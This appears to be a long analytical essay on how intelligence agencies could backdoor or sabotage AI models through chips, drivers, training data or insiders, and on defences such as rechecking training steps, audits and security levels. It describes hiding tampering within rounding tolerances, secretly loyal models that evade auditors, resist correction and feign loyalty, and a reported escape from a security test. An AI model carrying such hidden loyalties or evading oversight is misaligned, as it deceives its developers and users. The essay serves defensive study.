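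Tampering is also harder to detect if the attacker alters neighbouring steps. Checkpoints of a large model can take up terabytes, so a developer may save one only every 100 steps and recheck the run in 100-step segments. Rechecking about 30 segments would be enough to find one of 1,000 altered steps spread evenly over the run, but the developer would have to recheck about 2,600 if the attacker packed those steps into ten segments. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't predict which segments will be rechecked, so Nguyen and colleagues choose them using random numbers generated only after the checkpoints' hashes are recorded.

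### Why a recheck can miss the change

Rechecking an altered step on a second machine reveals the tampering only if that machine gives a different answer. If both machines have the same compromised driver, firmware or chip design, they may alter the step in the same way and give the same answer. The makers of fast16 prepared for this by spreading it to neighbouring computers. An agency that got its code into an official NVIDIA release wouldn't have to spread it, because the developer would install the release on both clusters.

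Rechecking training on another maker's chips makes it less likely that both runs are compromised in the same way, just as an unrelated compiler does in diverse double-compiling. But different chips round differently, so the developer has to allow a larger tolerance, and an attacker can hide a change within it. Suppose the developer accepts a segment if the two results differ by less than 1% of the distance the weights moved. Over 10,000 segments, an attacker who always pushed in the same direction, just inside the limit, could move the weights about 100 times further than random errors of the same size. One poisoned document in a batch of several thousand might also change the result by less than 1%. A backdoor can therefore be small enough to pass even if the developer rechecks the step that was tampered with.

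If a training run can be repeated exactly, the checker doesn't have to tolerate small differences in the results. Srivastava and colleagues did this by calculating at higher precision than they needed and then rounding. Rounding usually removes the differences between chips, but sometimes two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so the original machine records which way it rounded and the checking machine rounds the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. If someone repeats a whole run this way and the final weights don't match, about 20 comparisons of stored hashes are enough to find the first step that differs among a million. However, all three GPUs were NVIDIA's, so they could share a compromised driver.

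The most useful recent result is a language model whose training people can check on different makers' hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) releases a 1.6-billion-parameter model with its pretraining data, training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits.

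To make this possible, the researchers fixed the order of every sum. They also standardised some details that normally vary between chips. For example, some chips round once when calculating a × b + c and others round twice, and Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero while NVIDIA's don't. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so splitting the work differently doesn't change it.

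A driver that altered OPEN-1B's training on NVIDIA chips would produce a step that an Apple computer couldn't reproduce. An agency would have to compromise both companies' products in matching ways, or hope that nobody rechecked the steps it had changed. The researchers, who work at the AI company Gensyn, want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. A company that keeps its model secret can't ask the public to do this, but it could run the checks on its own machines.

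OPEN-1B doesn't show whether frontier developers could do the same. Their models are far larger, and fixing the order of every sum slows the calculations, because each chip can no longer use the order that is fastest for it. Shavit writes that a company would accept a 1% increase in the cost of training much more readily than a 20% increase. Cryptographic proofs of correct training are even further from practical use. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to train a fairly small image classifier on one batch of 16 examples.

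### Questioning the finished model

Even if nobody notices the tampering during training, testing the finished model may expose it. Sabotage that makes a model clearly worse should show up in ordinary capability tests, but a planted behaviour that appears only in certain conversations is harder to find.

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models were trained to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and to behave like normal assistants otherwise. The training set had about 60,000 invented conversations, including many that taught the models not to react to similar users or other politicians. In new conversations, all three models showed the harmful behaviour about 70% of the time when the condition was met, no more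 than 2.5% of the time when it wasn't, and no more than 1% of the time when the conversation was about a different politician.

The researchers then tested the models as an outside auditor might, without looking at the weights. They used five techniques, including asking about a loyalty directly and writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. They also used Petri, an automated tool that holds whole conversations with a model.

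Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew which kind of user activated it but not which politician it favoured. When they knew the politician, the most successful technique, direct questioning, worked 17% of the time on one model and 10% on the other two. When they knew both the politician and the kind of user, Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But even these results were hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it had any loyalty training.

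The failure may be partly due to how narrow the behaviour was. It didn't appear reliably in conversations unlike those in the training set, which made it harder to find but also less useful to an attacker. The samples were also small. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of responses, a sample of 30 still has about a 4% chance of missing it.

An auditor could instead test many possible politicians and conditions. Testing 1,000 of each, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 20 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger recommend starting with the most likely combinations. This would be easier for a developer worried about one particular government than for one with no suspect.

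Checking the training data was more successful. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked another language model to rate how worrying 100 random samples were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. When about 3% was poisoned, one of three did. The researchers consider a single flagged sample enough to start an investigation. That wouldn't work so well for a frontier model, where the poisoned share of the data might be closer to one in a million. In the 3% test, two of the roughly 97 harmless samples were false alarms. At that rate, a dataset of 100 million documents would produce about two million false alarms.

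A search of the stored training data would miss text that an agency replaced only in the cluster's memory, because the stored files would be clean. But a spot check that repeated the affected steps from those files would produce different weights. If the agency changed the stored files early enough, the spot checks would pass, but a search of the data might find the changes. Using both methods would cover more kinds of tampering than using either alone.

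The experiment also suggests that subtle behaviours take more work to plant. Fewer than 900 training examples were enough for a simple backdoor that made the 7-billion-parameter model declare its love for the politician every time it saw a fixed phrase. The secret loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations. If this difference holds for larger models, an agency would have to alter many more training steps to plant a secret loyalty than a simple backdoor, and spot checks would be more likely to find the changes. However, the experiment used cheap fine-tuning runs on fairly small models, and a better-resourced attacker might need fewer examples.

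### Looking inside the weights

White-box methods examine a model's weights and internal calculations. Lamerton and Roger didn't try them, but they cite two encouraging results. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model didn't. One of the useful tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

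In the other result, from 2024, Anthropic researchers used a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal values, to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This is promising for monitoring a model in use but less helpful before release, because the probe reacts when the trigger is present and an auditor may not know the trigger. Lamerton and Roger add that it might not work on models whose makers trained them to evade it. Goldwasser's proof also shows that for at least one simple class of models, no efficient test can find a backdoor even with full access to the weights.

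Banerjee and Aarne recommend running black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint, which could show when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. That would help a developer choose which training steps to repeat.

An audit can fairly confidently rule out behaviours that are common in the situations it tests. If n randomly chosen conversations contain no sign of a behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of similar conversations. For 30,000 clean conversations, that limit is one in 10,000. But those conversations provide almost no evidence against a backdoor that responds to a secret password, since a password that nobody has guessed won't appear in the sample.

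The result of an audit also depends on where the auditor runs the model. A test on separate hardware misses changes to how the model runs on the machines customers use. If the auditor tests on those machines instead, the compromised hardware or drivers could detect the test and run the model normally.

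## Whether an agency would choose this route

An agency that can alter a driver probably has other ways to change a model. It could put poisoned text on the public web, recruit one of the developer's employees, replace a checkpoint with an altered copy, or legally compel or pay the company to cooperate. Tampering with hardware or drivers makes sense only if it offers something these methods can't, or if they are unavailable. The choice also depends on whether the government wants to alter a model made in its own country or slow down a rival's training run.

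### Five routes

| Route | Access needed | Precision | Chance of exposure | Damage to own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | None | Low | Someone may find the text, but it is hard to trace | Developers at home may collect it too |
| Recruiting an insider | A trusted employee | High | Moderate, since the person may confess | Small unless exposed |
| Swapping weights | A stolen copy and write access to storage | High | High if the developer checks hashes | Small unless exposed |
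| Compelling or paying the company | Legal power or a willing company | High | Rises with the number of people who know | Lost trust and exports if exposed |
| Altering a lower layer | A supplier, a shipment or a software flaw | Enough for sabotage, usually low for subversion | Low on a few machines, higher in a public release | Large if both sides use the product |

These are rough judgements, since agencies don't publish how often their operations fail.

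Poisoning web text is the cheapest option, and in Anthropic's experiment 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray" because the outcome is uncertain. The agency also can't control who collects the text. A Chinese agency that wanted to poison an American coding model might also poison Alibaba's if Alibaba trained on the same pages.

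An insider can see the filters and reach the private data used in post-training. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025), estimates that the training data for one of Anthropic's sleeper-agent backdoors would cost about $30 to process at a commercial fine-tuning rate. Even if a secret loyalty needed a hundred times as much data, processing it would cost only $3,000. Getting the company to deploy the altered model is harder. Banerjee thinks an insider who broke into the deployment systems would run a high risk of being discovered. His best guess is that the insider would do better to give the altered model some real improvement and persuade colleagues to adopt it. An agency that had only altered a driver would have nobody inside the company to persuade them.

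Compulsion gives an agency the company's own engineers, but all of them then know about the operation. If each of n people has an independent chance q of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 30 people know about an operation and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 45%. The CIA kept its ownership of Crypto AG secret for decades partly because few employees knew.

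Compromising a lower layer, such as the hardware or drivers, has the advantage that nobody at the developer needs to know. But to subvert a model this way, an agency would need detailed knowledge of the model and probably a copy of its weights. It would most likely get these from an insider or by breaking into the developer's network, and either might also let it poison the training data or swap the weights directly. The lower layer becomes more attractive when the developer has closed these simpler routes, for example by signing its checkpoints and requiring several people to approve any change to the training data.

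Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because states have strong motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations. They add that states have a limited supply of software flaws that others don't know about, and may not want to use them on less important targets. They rank data poisoning as the main method, but their report doesn't cover sabotage of training infrastructure, so the ranking doesn't show that an agency would prefer data poisoning to an altered driver.

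### A model made at home

If the US government wanted to alter a model trained by an American company, it could ask the company for help and offer it contracts. Its laws apply to the chip designer and the cloud provider too. But the government is also one of the model's users. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

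A hidden behaviour in that model could harm other parts of the same government. If an agency made the model slant its answers about a foreign country, analysts in other departments would read the slanted answers too. The agency couldn't warn them without telling more people about the operation. A narrow trigger would reduce this risk, but a foreign agency that discovered the trigger could use it against American users.

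Exposure would also hurt exports. Cisco complained to the president after the public learned that the NSA had altered Cisco routers in transit. An altered GPU driver could do wider damage, because customers abroad would have reason to distrust NVIDIA's chips and every American AI service that runs on them.

The government also has easier ways to get much of what it might want. If officials need a model that behaves differently for them, they can buy one openly, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. If they want to know what a foreign ministry asks an American chatbot, they can try to collect the queries without changing the model. If they want to influence the answers, they could alter only the copy that serves the ministry. Changing the weights that everyone uses seems worse than any of these options.

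Officials who care more about their own power than about the country's interests may judge these drawbacks differently. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems openly loyal to them, so they would no longer need human supporters. Leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Senior officials could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion or weapons development.

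Of these three, only secret loyalty depends on hiding something in a model, and the leaders of an AI company are better placed to do that than an intelligence agency. Banerjee's May 2026 essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, points out that senior executives can reach the training systems directly and bypass monitoring. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This may not have been intentional, but people close to a developer could introduce that kind of favouritism without tampering with drivers.

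A home government would have most reason to compromise a model through hardware or drivers if the AI company had refused to help and officials had no legal way to force it. Even then, officials would need engineers who understood the supplier's software, and those engineers would become potential witnesses.

### A rival's training run

Suppose a government fears that a laboratory in a rival country will soon train a model with major military uses. The government may be satisfied with a delay and doesn't need the model to serve its interests, so the semantic gap matters much less.

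If sabotage wastes a share s of a cluster's work, a run that should take T days takes

T / (1 − s)

Wasting 5% of the work would extend a 90-day run by about five days, which engineers might put down to ordinary inefficiency. Wasting 25% would add 30 days, but engineers would be much more likely to investigate. Corrupting the model could cause a longer delay. If the damage began on day 30 and nobody recognised it until day 80, the developer might have to return to a checkpoint from day 30 and lose 50 days of work.

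Whether such delays are worth the risk depends on how close the race is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. With a gap that size, a single one-month delay wouldn't let China catch up, though repeated delays might. A month could matter more to a government that was nearly level with its rival or wanted time to negotiate.

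The United States could use this route more easily than China could. An American agency could intercept and alter NVIDIA chips that smugglers were taking to Chinese laboratories. China has no comparable power over the American companies that design the chips, so it would have to rely more on software flaws, insiders or makers of smaller components.

But the United States can also slow Chinese developers openly by refusing to sell them chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the supply of the best AI hardware is easy to disrupt and a powerful state could cut a rival off for months or even years. Secret sabotage would be most useful against a laboratory that already had enough chips. If the laboratory discovered it, Chinese developers would have another reason to switch to Huawei chips, and American agencies might lose access to later training runs.

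Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage models at current capability levels. Their reasons are that the United States and China aren't in an urgent race to build human-level AI and that AI isn't yet essential to weapons development, though they think both could change soon. Their reasoning fits the record, since past sabotage operations have mostly targeted military technology or critical infrastructure. This pattern also means the danger could grow quickly if governments started to treat training runs as weapons programmes.

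### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI). They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

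Several methods of sabotage involve the training stack. Insiders could tamper with weights or data, and hackers could corrupt gradients or interfere with the software that handles faulty GPUs. Large training runs already suffer many faults, so the victims might not realise they had been attacked. If covert sabotage failed, states could escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually to physical attacks on data centres.

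Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work as deterrence. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a government wouldn't know when to act, and it might not know how far a rival had got. A sabotaged developer could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. An attack might also lead to war. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking an American AI project.

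Others have raised related problems. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption, that states can detect some level of progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may see little reason to give in.

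In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads the critics. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas states would sabotage an AI project to stop it from becoming a threat. They propose treating fully automated AI research as the point at which sabotage becomes justified. They think such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if it can't be traced, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to slow down regardless of who would carry it out.

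This last argument works better for visible attacks than for tampering through a driver. A developer that blames its failures on bad hardware will repair the hardware and carry on, so the sabotage delays it without deterring it. An agency that wanted to send a warning would have to let the victim discover the sabotage, and the victim could then remove it. Covert sabotage through a lower layer may therefore suit a state that wants to delay a rival better than one that wants to change the rival's policy.

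The critics have the better case that MAIM would be unstable, particularly because states can see so little of their rivals' progress. But an agency might try sabotage even if MAIM is unstable. Uncertainty about a rival's progress might even make an agency act early, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to premature attacks. They also argue that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rivals' AI projects and prepare ways to disrupt them, since this is their normal work. That seems right, although preparing an attack demands much less of an agency than carrying one out.

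A developer's security affects which methods an agency can still use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence by sabotage requires security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Access through hardware and drivers could help keep projects in that range, because a developer might secure its network and vet its staff well enough to stop everyone except a state that could alter equipment before it arrived.

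### "Nobody but us"

An agency that leaves a weakness in a product risks someone else using it. The NSA has traditionally dealt with this risk by looking for weaknesses that only it can exploit, an approach known as "nobody but us" or NOBUS. Buchanan explains in the 2017 essay *Nobody But Us* that the United States tried to secure communications against every form of interception except those that were too difficult for other countries or inaccessible to them.

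Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. If nobody else has the computers, an agency can leave the flaw open without exposing its own country. Buchanan lists other advantages that could let an agency do the same, including control over cables, legal power over American companies and knowledge of a flaw that rivals are unlikely to find.

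Two cases show how the reasoning can fail. The random-number generator Dual EC seemed to meet the test, because only someone who knew a secret value could exploit its suspected backdoor. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had tied some contracts with the firewall maker Juniper to the use of Dual EC, despite concern among the company's engineers. In 2012, hackers linked to the Chinese government altered Juniper's copy of the generator. They didn't need the NSA's secret value, because they could change the generator itself. They returned in 2014 to add another way in. Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorised code until December 2015, as *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* recounts.

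The second case involved theft. The NSA reportedly used a Windows exploit called ETERNALBLUE for five years without telling Microsoft about the underlying flaw. One employee said the entire Defense Department would be vulnerable if an adversary got the exploit. The Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix by then, probably after a warning from the NSA, but hackers still used the exploit to infect hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers and disrupt Britain's National Health Service.

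A simple version of the agency's decision is to leave a weakness open only if

V > p × D

V is the value of exploiting a weakness, p is the chance that a rival will exploit it too, and D is the damage the rival could do. For the United States, D is very large for any weakness in NVIDIA's products, because most American developers train on them. p depends on the kind of weakness.

An ordinary flaw in a GPU driver fails the NOBUS test, since any capable agency might find it, and AI is making such flaws easier to find. A stolen or compelled signing key does better, because only someone who has the key can use it. NVIDIA's chips check firmware against a key fixed in the silicon, so intruders could not replace it the way they replaced Juniper's secret value, which was in software. But another agency could still steal the signing key, much as the Shadow Brokers obtained ETERNALBLUE. A trojan in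 the chip's design would reach American customers too, and no software update could remove the circuit.

Altering individual servers on their way to a foreign laboratory fits the test best, because American developers never receive those servers. The laboratory could still find the implant, and its government could then copy the method. This suggests that an agency wary of harming its own side would prefer altering a few servers to releasing a malicious driver, even though a driver is attractive because it can reach many more machines.

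Other governments may be less restrained. Buchanan writes that a country that depends little on digital systems, such as North Korea, has little reason to worry about leaving systems open to attack, and that Russia might be similarly careless. North Korea has hardly any frontier AI industry to protect, so its D is close to zero.

China has depended on NVIDIA too, which gives it some reason to keep the chips secure. If Chinese developers moved entirely to Huawei's chips, China would lose less from a weakness in NVIDIA's products, and the United States would lose little from one in Huawei's. Export controls and Chinese efforts to become self-sufficient could therefore make each side more willing to attack the other's hardware.

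### As models do more of the work

A subverted model is more useful to an agency when people give it more work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an operation by a Chinese agency in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. The agency subverts a coding model that many of those companies use, instead of breaking into them one at a time. The model adds subtle bugs when it recognises American software, and nobody discovers this for nine months.

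A small increase in the rate of flaws could be enough at that scale. Suppose 1% of code changes normally contain an exploitable flaw, and a subverted model raises that to 1.1%. A million changes would then contain about 1,000 extra flaws. The agency would still have to find them, and other countries' agencies could find them too, so the "nobody but us" problem would also apply to the code the model wrote.

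The spies in this scenario steal employees' credentials to learn how the developer filters its training data, then fill public code repositories with text that will pass the filters, all without touching a chip or driver. Agencies have more reason to subvert coding models as those models become more important, but that alone doesn't make hardware and drivers a better way to do it.

A compromised model's work inside AI companies may matter more than its work for governments. Banerjee argued in 2025 that a secret loyalty in Claude Opus 4 would have gained an attacker nothing, because the model wasn't capable enough to use it. He expected attackers to wait until a model could secretly pass its loyalty on to its successors. An attacker who starts earlier has to repeat the operation for each new model. If each attempt has a 10% chance of exposure, the chance of getting caught at least once over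 four generations is about 34%. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data* treats such attacks as potentially catastrophic once models match human experts at AI research.

People disagree about how hard it would be to instil the loyalty itself. The LessWrong discussion *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* includes the argument that a general loyalty is probably harder to instil than a simple backdoor, because the model has to work out what would help its principal in unfamiliar situations. One reader strongly disagrees, replying that a capable model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party is and roughly what it wants, so an attacker might only have to tell the model whom to serve. This is plausible, but writing an instruction in a prompt is easier than training a disposition into a model and concealing it. Another reader, commenting on Banerjee's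 May essay, questions whether "loyalty" is the right word for language models, which lack the continuity of a person.

Banerjee also thinks the loyalty has to survive the developer's later training. Companies keep updating their models after release, so an attacker can't wait for training to end. He concludes that the model would have to resist correction and perhaps pretend to be loyal to its developer. An agency with lasting access to a driver or storage system could instead restore the behaviour after each update. This is an advantage of attacking the lower layers, though each repair would take more work and create another chance of discovery.

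The same essay argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model acquires by accident. Banerjee gives five reasons, and some are weaker against an agency that comes in through hardware or drivers:

- Defenders may be able to copy the attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves. This could work whichever route the agency used, but Banerjee says only that it is possible.
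- Developers can monitor what employees ask their AI researchers to do, since he expects attackers to use those systems to create the loyalty. An agency that stole the weights and did the work on its own machines would leave no such messages.
- Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check one another. An agency inside a common supplier might reach several companies, although it would have to adapt the tampering to each model.
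- Catching an attacker once makes further attempts harder. Banerjee concedes that this helps less against states, because defenders can't easily prosecute foreign agencies or keep them out of a network.
- The list of likely beneficiaries is short. He estimates about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 people if defenders include everyone with access to training systems.

The last advantage doesn't depend on how the agency got in, so it may be the most useful against tampering with hardware or drivers. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors often failed to get a model to reveal its loyalty even when they knew which politician it favoured. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and that an attacker inside the training pipeline could compromise the monitoring system too.

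Banerjee expects several states to have secret insiders at frontier AI companies by the time AI research is automated. Access to a supplier can take years to arrange, so an agency that sees no value in subverting today's models still has a reason to start now. It could hold that access without changing any model, and auditors would then find no trace of it in the weights.

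## Relying on governments for protection against governments

A developer that fears a foreign intelligence agency may need help from its own government, which knows more about how such agencies work and can act against them. But a government that vets the developer's staff, recommends its suppliers or guards its buildings also gains more opportunity to compromise the developer's training systems. The developer has to work out which kinds of help it can accept without letting any party change a model alone.

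### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew on interviews with more than 30 experts to define five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: opportunists who look for easy targets
- SL3: criminal groups and insiders
- SL4: most ordinary operations by leading state hackers
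- SL5: most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker at the top level to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The upper levels have strict hardware requirements. At SL4, a company has to audit the source code of all the hardware it uses, and RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. At SL5, the company must either develop its own hardware or buy it from suppliers that a well-informed source continuously vets. RAND's example is the national security community, which could provide a short list of trusted suppliers. Similar limits apply to software.

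No AI company can meet these demands alone. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, relies on other companies to manufacture them. A developer also has no lawful way to find out whether a foreign agency has infiltrated a supplier, but its government might already know. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that companies will need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies at SL5 and the upper end of SL4.

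Reaching SL5 might not be enough, though. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

No AI laboratory seems to have a public, independent security rating in 2026. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May talk, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have some SL4 measures. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that includes security staff from the laboratories, but she stressed that the estimate was her own. The group's draft standard of March 2026 aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so presumably no laboratory had reached it when the draft came out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test, which doesn't suggest that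 laboratories have come much closer since the draft.

### Stopping theft and stopping tampering

RAND wrote its security levels to stop people from stealing model weights, and explicitly excluded model integrity. Some of its strictest measures therefore do little against tampering. At SL5, for example, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network that holds the weights, so copying out a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. But the limit applies only to outgoing data, so it would not stop a malicious driver update or the 250 poisoned documents in Anthropic's experiment, which would total only about one megabyte of text.

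Other measures on RAND's list protect integrity as well:

- The company keeps a read-only "gold image" of its security software and regularly compares the copies in use with it. RAND notes that a company could extend this to the integrity of the whole system. It would expose a driver that someone had altered on one machine, but not a malicious release that the company had copied into the gold image.
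- At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights also have to wait about 24 hours, so that other staff can object.
- Guards let nobody work on the machines alone, and inspectors check the equipment often for drill holes, replaced cables and added devices. This could reveal an implant that an agency had added in transit, but not an altered circuit inside a chip.
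- Monitoring logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. This doesn't prevent tampering but would help investigators afterwards.

Later work covers tampering directly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect American AI from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues extend SL5 to integrity and availability. Their draft lets only tested and signed code run on machines with access to the weights, and requires companies to screen all outside data for poisoning before using it. They admit that no current screening method can reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

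Thiergart and colleagues also find security gaps in the chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a secure enclave in the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attack on that processor could undermine the GPU too. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. But chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to ask now. A single customer may have little influence.

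### The case for government help

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argues that companies won't reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic, thinks the main problem is money. He guesses that SL5 might cost a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't. A government could pay part of the cost or require every company to meet the same standard.

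He also thinks governments have the best attackers. A company normally tests its defences by hiring a red team, a group of experts who try to break in. But a state can plant spies among the staff or tamper with a supplier's products, which a commercial red team can't do. Without testers who have worked at that level, a company may not know whether its defences are good enough.

Governments can also do things that companies legally can't. Employment law limits what a company may ask job applicants, and Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier vetting scheme as the best approximation private firms can manage. They leave open whether it would be enough without government involvement. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add that governments can share classified intelligence about threats and fund protections that no company could justify commercially.

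The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority. An advantage of deterrence is that the government can threaten a foreign state without access to the developer's systems. But it would have to find the sabotage and identify who did it before carrying out the threat, and its investigators would probably want access for that. Deterrence also doesn't protect against the developer's own government.

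### The case against

Governments have often failed to protect their own secrets. Ladish points out that Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by starting with its less secure contractors. They also stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including security clearance forms, which ask about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. If a government collected similar files on AI laboratory staff, a foreign agency that stole them would learn whom it could blackmail or recruit, and the home government's own agencies would have the same information.

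Government security procedures may also suit AI companies badly. Thiergart says that US clearances take too long and that many technical staff, including some who would be hard to replace, aren't American citizens. Dividing information into compartments, as secret government programmes do, would slow research. Ladish adds that governments are bureaucratic and can't match the industry's salaries, and that most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies. He also worries that a government could abuse exclusive control over very powerful AI. He still favours a partnership because he sees no other way to reach SL5.

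A government red team that finds an unknown flaw in a GPU driver has learned how to break into every laboratory that uses the driver. RAND notes that the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report such flaws or keep them for its own use. A developer could invite the team to attack a copy of its cluster that holds no valuable models, but the team would still learn about any flaws it found in the driver.

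For an American developer, the case for some government help seems stronger. A foreign agency has more reason to attack the developer's models than the US government does, and much of the help, such as money, guards outside the building and warnings about foreign operations, gives officials little opportunity to alter a model. The danger grows when the government chooses the components, runs the site or holds the signing keys.

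A developer outside the United States gets less protection from its own government. The French government could vet a French laboratory's employees, but it has no special ability to inspect NVIDIA's firmware. The American government is best placed to do that, but it is also one of the governments the laboratory might worry about.

### Advice without access

A developer could take a government's advice without giving that government access, as with the SL5 draft. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, and anyone can read the draft and object to it. It includes the NSA's "Rule of Two", which calls for two layers of encryption from different suppliers, and a developer can see for itself why that helps.

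A government's security advice doesn't protect a developer against that same government if the developer can't check it. Dual EC, the random-number generator with the suspected NSA backdoor, was part of a published American standard. RAND's short list of trusted suppliers has the same weakness. An agency that secretly controlled a supplier, as the CIA controlled Crypto AG, could put that supplier on the list.

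Following a warning is generally safer than following a recommendation. If officials say a certain network card contains an implant, the developer can replace it with another make of its own choosing. If the warning was false, the developer loses some money but hasn't installed anything the government picked.

### Requiring several people to approve a change

If nobody can change training code or install a driver alone, an agency has to recruit or deceive several people. Suppose each approver has an independent chance q of working for the agency, and a change needs n approvals. If there is also a chance c that something compromises all the approvers together, the chance that a malicious change gets through is

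P = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If q is 1% and c is zero, a second approver reduces the risk from 1% to 0.01%. But if c is 0.5%, the risk with two approvers is 0.51%, and adding a third barely changes it.

Several things could defeat all the approvers at once. A secret legal order to the company would bind every employee who had to carry it out. One agency might have vetted all the approvers and cleared its own recruits. An attacker could alter the software that counts the approvals, or change the driver through a supplier's update that everyone approves in good faith.

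Giving approval rights to people in different countries would help against a legal order, because no single government could compel them all. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, protects that system's master key in a similar way. At least three of seven volunteers from around the world must normally be present before staff can use the key. But governments can cooperate. The CIA and West German intelligence owned Crypto AG together, and Swiss intelligence later kept their secret. Approvers from allied countries may therefore be less independent than they appear.

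### Evaluators who don't depend on the supplier

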